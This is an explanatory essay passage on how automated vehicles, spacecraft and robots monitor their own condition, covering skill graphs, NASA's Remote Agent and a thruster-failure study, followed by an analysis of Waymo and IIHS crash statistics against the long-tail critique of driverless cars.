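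This reply assumes that the car itself must monitor whether it is still within its operating domain. An operator with a fixed route and a weather forecast can do some of this remotely, but can't detect a patch of ice that nobody has reported. The argument is strongest where conditions change faster than the operator can learn of them.

### From a dirty lens to a lower speed

A skill graph is a diagram of the abilities a car needs and what each one depends on. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017), an earlier paper from the Braunschweig group, describes two uses for the diagram. During development, engineers attach safety requirements to each ability. On the road, software uses measurements to rate how well the car can currently perform each one. The paper calls the diagram a "skill graph" in the first use and an "ability graph"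 in the second. Here "skill graph" covers both.

Suppose that mud splashes onto the camera of a car that is following its lane:

1. Lane keeping depends on steering and on lane detection, and lane detection depends on the camera.
2. The camera still delivers pictures, so a check of whether it is working finds no fault. But the software now detects lane markings only up to 24 metres ahead, instead of 60.
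3. The software lowers its rating for lane detection. It then lowers the rating for lane keeping, which can't be better than the lane detection it depends on. The rating for steering stays the same.
4. The designers have required the car to see at least three seconds of its lane ahead. Its permitted speed falls from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) to 8 (29 km/h).

The numbers are invented, but engineers have proposed this kind of response for real systems. *How to Drive* (2024) describes an earlier skill network that monitored measures such as tyre grip and the accuracy of the car's position, and adjusted the maximum speed accordingly.

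The graph saves designers from writing a separate rule for each fault, such as one that limits a car's speed when its brakes get hot. Low sun or fog would also shorten the distance at which the software detects markings, and the car would slow down without a rule for fog. The graph can also include alternatives. If the car can find its lane from a detailed map, the designers can add a second branch and let lane keeping take the better of the two ratings. But if the car uses the same muddy camera to find its position on the map, the second branch's rating will be too high unless the designers have included that dependency in the graph.

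According to Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021), in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, experts draw skill graphs by hand with few guidelines and make mistakes, especially when the operating domain changes. For instance, a company that extends its service from dry roads to wet ones may update one graph and forget another. Jatzkowski and colleagues propose recording the experts' knowledge once and generating the graphs from it. This would make the graphs consistent with each other, but a dependency that no expert thought of would still be missing from all of them.

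### Choosing what to measure

A car often can't measure the most important quantities on the road, such as the number of pedestrians it has failed to see. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem. The report comes from a project in which about 40 institutions worked to improve four German prototype vehicles that share one design.

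Engineers choose what a car should monitor by considering both hazards and component faults. Safety engineers start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian on a crossing, and ask which measurement would warn of it. Since the car can't measure how often it misses pedestrians, they use substitutes, such as the time of day, the weather, or the disagreement between several versions of the detection program. The specialists who build each component start from its faults. A camera, for example, can overheat, be overwhelmed by sunlight or be covered by a plastic bag, and they suggest a signal for each fault. To detect when a computer fails completely, they suggest having it send a regular "heartbeat" message that a separate computer checks for.

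The substitutes can fail in the same way as what they replace. Several detection programs trained on the same pictures may all miss a person in an unusual costume, and their agreement would look like confidence. The language-model agents that reviewed copies of their own work had a similar weakness.

Schubert and colleagues deliberately postpone deciding how bad a reading must be before the car reacts, which is one of the hardest choices. If a monitor checks the car once a second and wrongly reports a serious fault once in 100,000 checks, a car that runs for ten hours a day will make an unnecessary stop about every three days. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would make 360 unnecessary stops a day, some of them in front of buses and ambulances. Raising the threshold reduces these stops but lets more real faults go undetected.

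They also tried to extend their process from choosing measurements to choosing responses, but found no straightforward way to do so. Their report contains no driving tests. It describes how people from different fields reached agreement, which was evidently difficult, and shows how much work it takes to turn the idea of a skill graph into a car that uses one.

### When monitors work against each other

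A car may have one monitor for its hardware, another for its driving functions and a third for its security. *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Schlatow et al., 2017) warns that these monitors can reach conflicting decisions, with possibly catastrophic effects, unless engineers design them together.

Suppose a car's main processor overheats, and the hardware monitor slows it down. The obstacle-detection software then starts to miss its deadlines, so the monitor for driving functions starts a backup program, which runs on the same processor and heats it further. Each response is sensible given the information that monitor has. To avoid the loop, at least one monitor needs information that both programs share a processor, the sort of fact Nolte and colleagues want the self-representation to contain.

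A single central monitor wouldn't handle every fault, because some leave no time for deliberation. Nolte and colleagues point out that a decision such as whether to change lanes can take seconds, while the car must compensate for a critical error much sooner. They therefore want monitoring to inform ordinary decisions and expect that a car may also need a separate, faster fallback. Such a design combines a self-model with something close to a reactive system.

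### Predicting when assisted driving will end

A driver who knows that the automation will disengage in half a minute can prepare to take over. In *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), working with partners including the Delft University of Technology, built a predictor to give drivers this kind of notice. They installed it in a modified Volvo with a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. They treated the driving system as a black box and used recorded trips to learn where it tended to be available.

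Their program divides the road into ten-metre pieces and gives each a score. Each score starts at 5, and the program multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 for each condition: 0.83 for light rain, 0.75 for heavy rain, 0.83 for busy traffic, 0.5 for a sharp bend and 0 for a roundabout. If the score reaches a threshold, the program predicts that automation will be available. The researchers set the middle threshold, 3.76, to match the system's usual behaviour, and added a stricter and a looser one. The table applies their numbers to typical conditions.

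| Conditions on a main road | Score | Strict (4.95) | Middle (3.76) | Loose (1.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and straight | 5.00 | available | available | available |
| Light rain | 4.15 | unavailable | available | available |
| Heavy rain | 3.75 | unavailable | unavailable | available |
| Light rain and busy traffic | 3.44 | unavailable | unavailable | available |
| Heavy rain and a sharp bend | 1.88 | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable |

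The program recognised 99.6 per cent of the cases in which automation was available and 97.5 per cent of those in which it was not. Errors in the remaining 2.5 per cent are more dangerous, because the driver expects automation that is not available. When the car entered a new stretch of road, the program's first estimate of how long automation would remain available or unavailable was usually within 20 seconds of the truth, and the program corrected it as the car drove.

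Seven drivers tested the system for 70 hours. The car warned them 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation, and they typically took control 20 to 25 seconds before the automation actually became unavailable. De Campos and colleagues take this as a sign that the warnings were useful. But the drivers all worked for the companies involved, they drove the same route repeatedly, and the researchers corrected the route data during the study. De Campos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that the system would be as accurate on other roads.

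The researchers also chose to count the system as unavailable in towns, even though it could sometimes be switched on there, so the program was partly predicting their own rule. Even a perfect prediction of availability wouldn't warn a driver that an available system was about to misread a lane marking. This self-model is mostly a map of places where the car's software has worked before, which is useful to a driver but can't reveal that a sensor has just come loose.

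### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

A spacecraft is a better candidate for an explicit self-model than a car, because no mechanic can reach it and radio signals may take minutes to arrive. In May 1999 NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Flight controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands itself.

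*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the Remote Agent program kept track of its spacecraft's condition. One part of the program, Livingstone, held a general description of each component in each of its possible states, or modes. A switch, for example, could be on, off or stuck on. Livingstone followed every command the rest of Remote Agent sent and compared the sensor readings with what the descriptions predicted. It accepted only combinations of modes that were consistent with all the readings.

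Suppose Remote Agent commands the camera's power switch to turn off, but the readings show that the camera still has power. Those readings fit a switch that is stuck on, not one that is working and off. The same reasoning works for parts without a sensor of their own. If a valve has received the command to open and the spacecraft doesn't turn as it should, the valve may be stuck shut. Livingstone could then recommend a repair. If no repair was available, another part of the program made a new plan that took the fault into account.

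The engineers tested Remote Agent with simulated faults that it could not distinguish from real ones. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes simulations of a camera switch stuck on, a loss of communication on the spacecraft's data bus, a thruster valve stuck shut and a failed sensor. The stuck switch was meant to make the current plan fail, so that Remote Agent would have to produce a new one in which the camera stayed on. In March 1999 the mission's managers asked the team not to turn the real camera off, because of possible temperature effects. The team therefore left the simulated fault in place for the whole test, which prevented Remote Agent from turning the camera off.

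Remote Agent ran the spacecraft for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. Then, on the morning of 18 May, it failed to shut down the ion engine when expected, according to a Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) statement that Energy Daily published as *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999). The cause was a deadlock in the part of the program that carried out plans, where two processes were each waiting for a signal from the other. The error depended on unlucky timing, and ground tests had not revealed it.

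Livingstone could not have diagnosed this fault. Its descriptions covered switches, valves and thrusters but not the programs that made up Remote Agent, so the self-model left out the software that was using it. A heartbeat monitor might have detected that a process had stopped, but only if it tracked the right one, because other parts of Remote Agent kept running. People on the ground noticed the fault instead. They could also take back control easily, because all communication between Remote Agent and the spacecraft passed through a small separate program that could shut it off. Nayak and colleagues say this arrangement helped to persuade the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

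By then Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. The team designed a six-hour test with three simulated faults and ran it a little over two days later. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, disregarded a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched to a steering method that didn't need a stuck thruster. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced complete success, and Bernard and colleagues likewise report that it met 100 per cent of its objectives despite "a couple of bugs". Both statements are accurate, but each objective was an ability to demonstrate at least once, such as making a new plan after a failure, so a program could meet them all and still deadlock within its first two days.

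The team could not have measured reliability on the ground either. It managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic test systems, so it did most of its testing on simpler simulators. It also did not test conventional flight software with the same faults. Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent's behaviour is the same in kind as that of ordinary fault protection, since both act on the spacecraft's current state. But engineers specify it differently. They describe the components, and the program derives the responses, including some that nobody wrote down. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on an Earth-imaging satellite, again with simulated faults.

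### An underwater robot with a failed thruster

The UX-1 is a robot built to map flooded, abandoned mines, where it is also out of reach. It is a sphere half a metre across with eight thrusters. In *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy*, Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues (2021) gave it a second controller that supervises the ordinary one. This supervisor holds a formal description of the robot that lists the functions it has to perform, the alternative ways of performing each, and the thrusters each alternative needs.

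Four thrusters move the robot horizontally and the other four vertically. If one of the horizontal thrusters fails, the supervisor marks every arrangement that needs it as unavailable. It then chooses the best remaining one, in which the other thruster on the damaged side runs at normal power and the two on the opposite side run at half, so the robot doesn't turn. If the robot is descending at the time, the supervisor records the fault but changes nothing until the robot starts to move horizontally.

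Aguado and colleagues compared this with a simpler response, which turns off the matching thruster on the other side. They tested both in a simulation in which the robot went down a shaft, along a tunnel and back. With all its thrusters working, the trip took 70.2 seconds.

| Failed thruster | Trip with self-model | Trip with simple rule | Reaction with self-model | Reaction with simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
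| Horizontal | 168.7 s | 203.2 s | 1.81 s | 0.91 s |
| Vertical | 88.3 s | 113.1 s | 1.09 s | 0.72 s |

The self-model shortened the trips by 17 and 22 per cent but made the robot slower to react. That trade-off is good for a slow robot but would probably be bad for a car at speed. Aguado and colleagues attribute the shorter trips to their method never turning off a healthy thruster. I am not sure this is the whole explanation, because one thruster at full power and two at half should push about as hard as the two at full power that the simple rule leaves. They also give only one time for each condition, so the normal variation between trips is unknown.

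Both versions of the robot had information about the failed thruster and responded to it, so the comparison is between a detailed self-model and a very simple one. It can't show how a robot without a self-model would behave. The detailed version was also limited to arrangements that the engineers had prepared. If two thrusters for the same direction failed, it could only report that no arrangement was available.

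Aguado and colleagues admit that a few "if" statements would have done the same job, and they expect that fault-handling software designed for one particular vehicle would usually react faster or keep the vehicle closer to its path. They argue for the self-model because it saves engineering effort. As components and kinds of task are added, the combinations that need an "if" statement multiply and programmers lose track of them, whereas a formal description needs only a new entry for each new part. That is a good reason to build a self-model, but it doesn't show that the machine is unsafe without one.

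### Driving software with and without a separate checker

Companies that build driverless cars disagree about how much of the driving to leave to a single neural network. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data into steering and speed commands, and training adjusts the whole network together. In a modular design, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, so engineers can inspect what passes between the programs.

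Tesla is the best-known defender of end-to-end learning. In its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, in early 2024, the company announced that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued publicly that programmers can't write down every trade-off a driver makes, such as whether to go through a deep puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. He added that information is lost when one program passes a summary to the next. He also said that such a network doesn't have to be opaque, because it can also produce a map of the occupied space around the car or an explanation in words. The British company Wayve has long made a similar case, adding that a system that learns the whole task should adapt more easily to new cities.

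Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain. Its cars therefore carry a separate AI-based safety system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also reports better results from a few large models than from many small ones, so its objection is mainly to trusting a network's output without checking it.

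A checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 kilometres and the checker catches 99 per cent of them. The car then follows a dangerous path once every million kilometres. But if half of the dangerous paths come from errors that both make, such as failing to detect the same pedestrian, the checker misses that half, and the car follows a dangerous path about once every 20,000 kilometres. Waymo calls its layer independent but doesn't explain whether it uses the same sensor data or training examples as the planner. It also doesn't report how often the layer steps in, how often it is right to do so or how many dangerous paths it misses. The company's low crash rates are for the whole car, so they don't measure this layer's contribution.

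Neither design determines what the car represents about itself. To check a path against physical limits, Waymo's layer must contain figures for how hard the car can brake and turn. Waymo does not specify whether these are factory constants or estimates that the car updates as it drives. If they are constants, the layer will approve a path that needs braking of 5 metres per second squared even when faded brakes can deliver only 3. Waymo has other ways of finding weaknesses, including a program that reviews recorded driving for mistakes, but the findings reach the car only when the company retrains or updates its software.

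An end-to-end network learns how a car responds to its controls from recordings of real driving. If most of the recorded cars had sound brakes, the network will have learned to drive a car like that. It might still adapt to weaker brakes if it receives its own recent commands and speeds, because it could then detect that the car is slowing less than usual. The extra outputs that Elluswamy describes would not show whether the network adapts, since they mostly describe the street rather than the car. An outsider would have to weaken the brakes on a test track and see whether the car left a longer gap. A human driver supervising the network may notice the change, but a driverless taxi has nobody in that role.

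Either kind of software can run alongside conventional monitoring of sensors, computers and brakes. Schubert and colleagues note that Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, has described a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle and coordinates its duplicate systems, and that Waymo applies comparable principles. They assume that these companies choose what to monitor systematically, but know of no company that has published its method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one company's cars would detect a fault that another's would miss.

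### The comparison that is missing

Of these projects, only the underwater simulation tested two ways of handling the same fault in the same vehicle. De Campos and colleagues report no drives without their predictor, and the engineers on the other projects showed what monitoring can do but didn't measure how the machine would have performed without it. Engineers could make a proper comparison for cars by smearing one car's lens or weakening its brakes by varying amounts on a test track, and running each test with the monitoring on and off. They would have to count unnecessary stops as well as collisions, and include small faults that don't show in ordinary driving.

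A fair test would also compare the monitored car with one designed from the start to work without a monitor, like the speed-capped car in the fading-brakes example. Engineers could compare the two cars' risk at the same average speed, or their average speeds at the same level of risk. Disconnecting the monitor from a car designed to rely on it would exaggerate the monitor's value, because that car would keep driving at full speed with a dirty lens.

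## Crash statistics and the claim that driving needs general intelligence

A test track can show how a driverless car handles a dirty lens, but not events that nobody thought to stage. Many critics believe that safety depends on how a car handles such events, and that this takes general judgement, the ability to act sensibly in a situation for which neither rules nor training examples prepared it. If they are right, a car could monitor its brakes and cameras perfectly and still be dangerous. Driverless taxis have now driven enough on public roads for their crash records to test part of this claim.

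### The long-tail argument

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. In a 2016 interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that driverless cars learn from examples, and rare situations supply few of them. A person who has hardly ever seen a parade can still work out that they should stop and wait, but a car might not even recognise the crowd as people. Marcus reprinted the interview in an August 2023 column, *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, and wrote that nearly every word still applied.

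An unusual situation can consist entirely of familiar parts. Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car's training data will include plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination. A hundred ordinary features can be combined three at a time in 161,700 ways.

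Some people who build driverless vehicles agree with part of this. Edwin Olson, who runs the driverless-shuttle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew (2026) that general vision software handles unusual sights fairly well, but that cases involving human behaviour are harder because they require reasoning. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in July 2021 that general self-driving would require solving a large part of real-world AI, and that he hadn't expected it to be so hard. In a 2023 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued that a program's probability estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.

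Koopman and Marcus disagree about what follows. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, denies only that machine learning has common sense of its own. He thinks driverless taxis might be safe enough if remote humans supply it. Marcus thought in 2023 that the industry might need a different technology altogether.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. Every such mistake therefore confirms the argument, and no safe journey counts against it. Crash records can still show whether these mistakes are frequent enough to make the cars more dangerous than human drivers, which is a more useful thing to test.

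### How the forecasts fared

Rodney Brooks, whose reactive robots started the argument over models in the 1980s, is the easiest sceptic to check because he dates his forecasts and grades them every January. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would carry passengers between arbitrary points in a major US city before 2032, even within a restricted area. By 2024 Waymo appeared to offer such a service to anyone in San Francisco.

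Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges that his forecasts held up well overall and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He keeps a separate category for developments that seem to have happened early but rely on human help that the companies do not disclose. Whether his forecast of 2032 has failed therefore depends on whether a taxi that sometimes relies on advice from a person counts as driverless. He now expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business survives, and he thinks only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter in the United States.

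A week after California let Waymo and its rival Cruise carry paying passengers across San Francisco at all hours, Marcus wrote in his 2023 column that this was an accident waiting to happen. Two months later a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors eventually closed Cruise. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". That verdict was premature, because Waymo kept driving and expanded to several more cities.

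The optimists' forecasts did worse. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, a small one in Austin with an employee in each car. In 2026 it moved the service's closing time from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk explained that the cars still had to learn to avoid pets in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

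Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, had a flawless ride in an early Waymo prototype in 2013 and concluded that self-driving was imminent. In 2025, he acknowledged that the problem was still unsolved and that many people were still helping the cars (Electrek, 2025). In a later interview, quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, he explained that when failure has serious consequences, it is easy to build a demonstration but hard to turn it into a product. A perfect half-hour drive shows only that the car makes fewer than a few mistakes an hour, while human drivers go hundreds of thousands of miles between injury crashes.

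### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Only Waymo has published enough data to support a detailed comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. The table gives the rates per million miles.

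| Area | Million miles | Any injury, Waymo | Any injury, human | Serious injury or death, Waymo | Serious injury or death, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
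| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The human figures are estimates, and Waymo builds them in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drove on the same kinds of road.
2. It counts vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A driverless car that also had one crash in 100 miles would be equally safe, yet it would look twice as dangerous beside the lower figure.
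3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts.
4. It raises the human rate of injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that people do not report 32 per cent of them to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries.

Without the fourth step, the human rate for all areas would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74 per cent, down from 82. Waymo also counts every crash in which its car was hit, whoever was at fault.

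The 95 per cent figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A fleet with the same underlying risk might by chance have had anywhere from one to eight or nine, so the true reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 per cent. The results for single cities are even less certain. In Atlanta, an average human driver would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so there is about a 15 per cent chance that they would have had none.

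The benchmark includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would set a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that used a stricter benchmark by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models, which have better safety equipment. Injury claims were 90 per cent lower for Waymo's cars than for recent models, and 92 per cent lower than for all cars.

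The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo's five areas have little snow, and its freeway driving is too recent to analyse. So the figures are strong evidence, but only for a comparison with average drivers on city streets in mild weather.

### An independent count by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, used a different method to compare the same company with human drivers. Its paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used the crash reports that driverless-car companies must send to the federal road-safety regulator. Until mid-2025, companies had to report almost any contact, so the reports included minor bumps that a human driver would never report to the police.

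The researchers therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. They merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents and discarded those that took place off public roads, involved a human at the wheel or weren't really crashes. Of the remaining 736, they judged only 159 clearly or possibly reportable. Police had been involved in 68 per cent of the crashes the researchers rated clearly reportable and 16 per cent of those they rated not reportable, which suggests that their judgements were sensible.

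Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the human drivers' rate of 4.06, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on only two crashes in roughly half a million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. It is therefore no evidence that Waymo is more dangerous there, and very little evidence that it is safer. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.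 Its rate of crashes with cyclists was also higher than the human rate, by 19 per cent, but that figure is based on only three crashes. Waymo's larger and later record shows 86 per cent fewer crashes that injure cyclists.

The San Francisco result depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis work. If those streets are as dangerous as Waymo estimates, the 35 per cent reduction underestimates the difference. Even compared with the much lower IIHS rate, though, Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

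IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage figures. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo reports the same 82 per cent reduction for crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

### The crashes that remain

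Most of Waymo's crashes do not look like failures of the judgement that safe driving needs, in which one might expect a car to hit something that a person would have understood. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The smallest reduction was 48 per cent, for rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

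Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, extended the comparison to every company that files federal reports. Since most of them don't publish mileage, Jang compared only the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Crashes that involved no other road user also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. The mix of crash types doesn't show how often a company's cars crash, and four-fifths of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's.

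The pattern suggests that the cars' advantage comes mainly from constant attention. They see in every direction and do not speed or drink, none of which requires understanding events such as parades.

To find out what the remaining crashes had in common, journalists at the newsletter Understanding AI read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or inflated an airbag. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) sorted them as follows:

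- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.
- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction.
- In 12, another vehicle or a cyclist ran into a moving Waymo.
- In 2, nobody touched the Waymo.
- In 4, the fault was mixed or unclear.

Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might have been partly to blame. Waymo's other possible mistakes came from excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place or staying there too long. Choosing where to stop takes judgement, so these mistakes give the critics some support. An uncertain car can nearly always avoid hitting anything by stopping, but it needs some understanding of the scene to recognise when stopping is itself dangerous.

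Waymo's benchmark misses some of that hazard because it excludes crashes in which the Waymo made no contact. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, since the human figures come from police records, which list only the vehicles that made contact. But it also leaves out the kind of harm that a badly chosen stop is most likely to cause, and a blocked fire engine would not appear in any crash statistics. In the most dramatic crash in the review, which the benchmark excludes, a pickup truck collided with a car that was steering round a stopped Waymo, and fell off the road onto the street below.

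Waymo's own wording may also have influenced the journalists. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports and instructed it to use only the physical contact. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes the misses to how the companies describe events. The journalists were reading the same kind of document, though they may be harder to influence than a language model.

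### Other companies

Waymo's competitors can't yet claim a similar record. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Zoox had 18 crashes in California in the first part of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, which could be a high or low rate. Tesla reported two injury crashes in Austin in July 2025 and none from August to the following spring, but Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts most of the important details in its reports.

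Raw counts can mislead even when the mileage is known. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Some of the fall may reflect better driving, but the regulator also stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025.

The federal reports cover only the United States, so neither IIHS's study nor Jang's includes the large driverless fleets in China. Those fleets drive in different traffic and report to different authorities, so Waymo's results can't substitute for theirs. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can say the same of the industry as a whole.

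### Deaths and unfamiliar cities

Fatal crashes are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. If a fleet causes them at a rate *r* per mile, the chance that it causes none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3. A record of no fatal crashes in *N* miles therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the fleet's rate is below 3/*N*. For 271 million miles, this limit is 1.1 per 100 million. In recent years about 1.2 people have died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet with no fatal crashes over this distance would barely be shown to be safer than average.

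The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. A calculation that assumes no fatal crashes can therefore apply only to crashes that a Waymo caused. Counting all involvement, regardless of fault, gives a fairer comparison. In IIHS's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo was involved in two, excluding the Dallas crash, which happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be involved in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

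More driving will make the estimate more precise. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace the fleet will reach 500 million miles in a little over a year, and if it has still caused no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate will be 0.6 per 100 million miles. By then, however, Waymo will have changed its software many times. Human driving habits change slowly, but one update can change how every car in a fleet drives and may introduce the same new mistake in all of them.

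Insurers face a related problem when a fleet enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated how much weight an insurer should give to Waymo's own record in each of four cities and how much to give the average across cities. The weights on Waymo's own record were between 0.12 and 0.46, based on 648 crashes over 116 million miles. For example, if Waymo had 3 crashes per million miles in one city and the average across cities were 5, a weight of 0.3 would give a best estimate of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5, or 4.4. Tens of millions of miles in a city therefore leave that city's own crash rate uncertain, and they are even weaker evidence of the rate in another city, such as Boston or Denver.

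Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, so this is evidence that the software has not merely memorised Phoenix and San Francisco. The result is little evidence of how well it drives in snow, which Atlanta rarely gets.

### How often something new turns up

Koopman compares the long tail of rare driving events to a lottery. Someone who studied a million US Powerball tickets would probably never see the grand prize (odds of about 1 in 292 million) and might conclude that it didn't exist. A serious crash can likewise be too rare to appear in a large sample of driving data. More data reveal more kinds of rare events, but there may be too many kinds to ever list nearly all of them.

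The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has recorded a million odd encounters, and that 500 kinds appear exactly once. If any one of these encounters had come last, it would have been new to the fleet only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 500 in a million. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is therefore about 0.05 per cent. If the fleet has 6,000 such encounters a week, it will meet about three new kinds a week.

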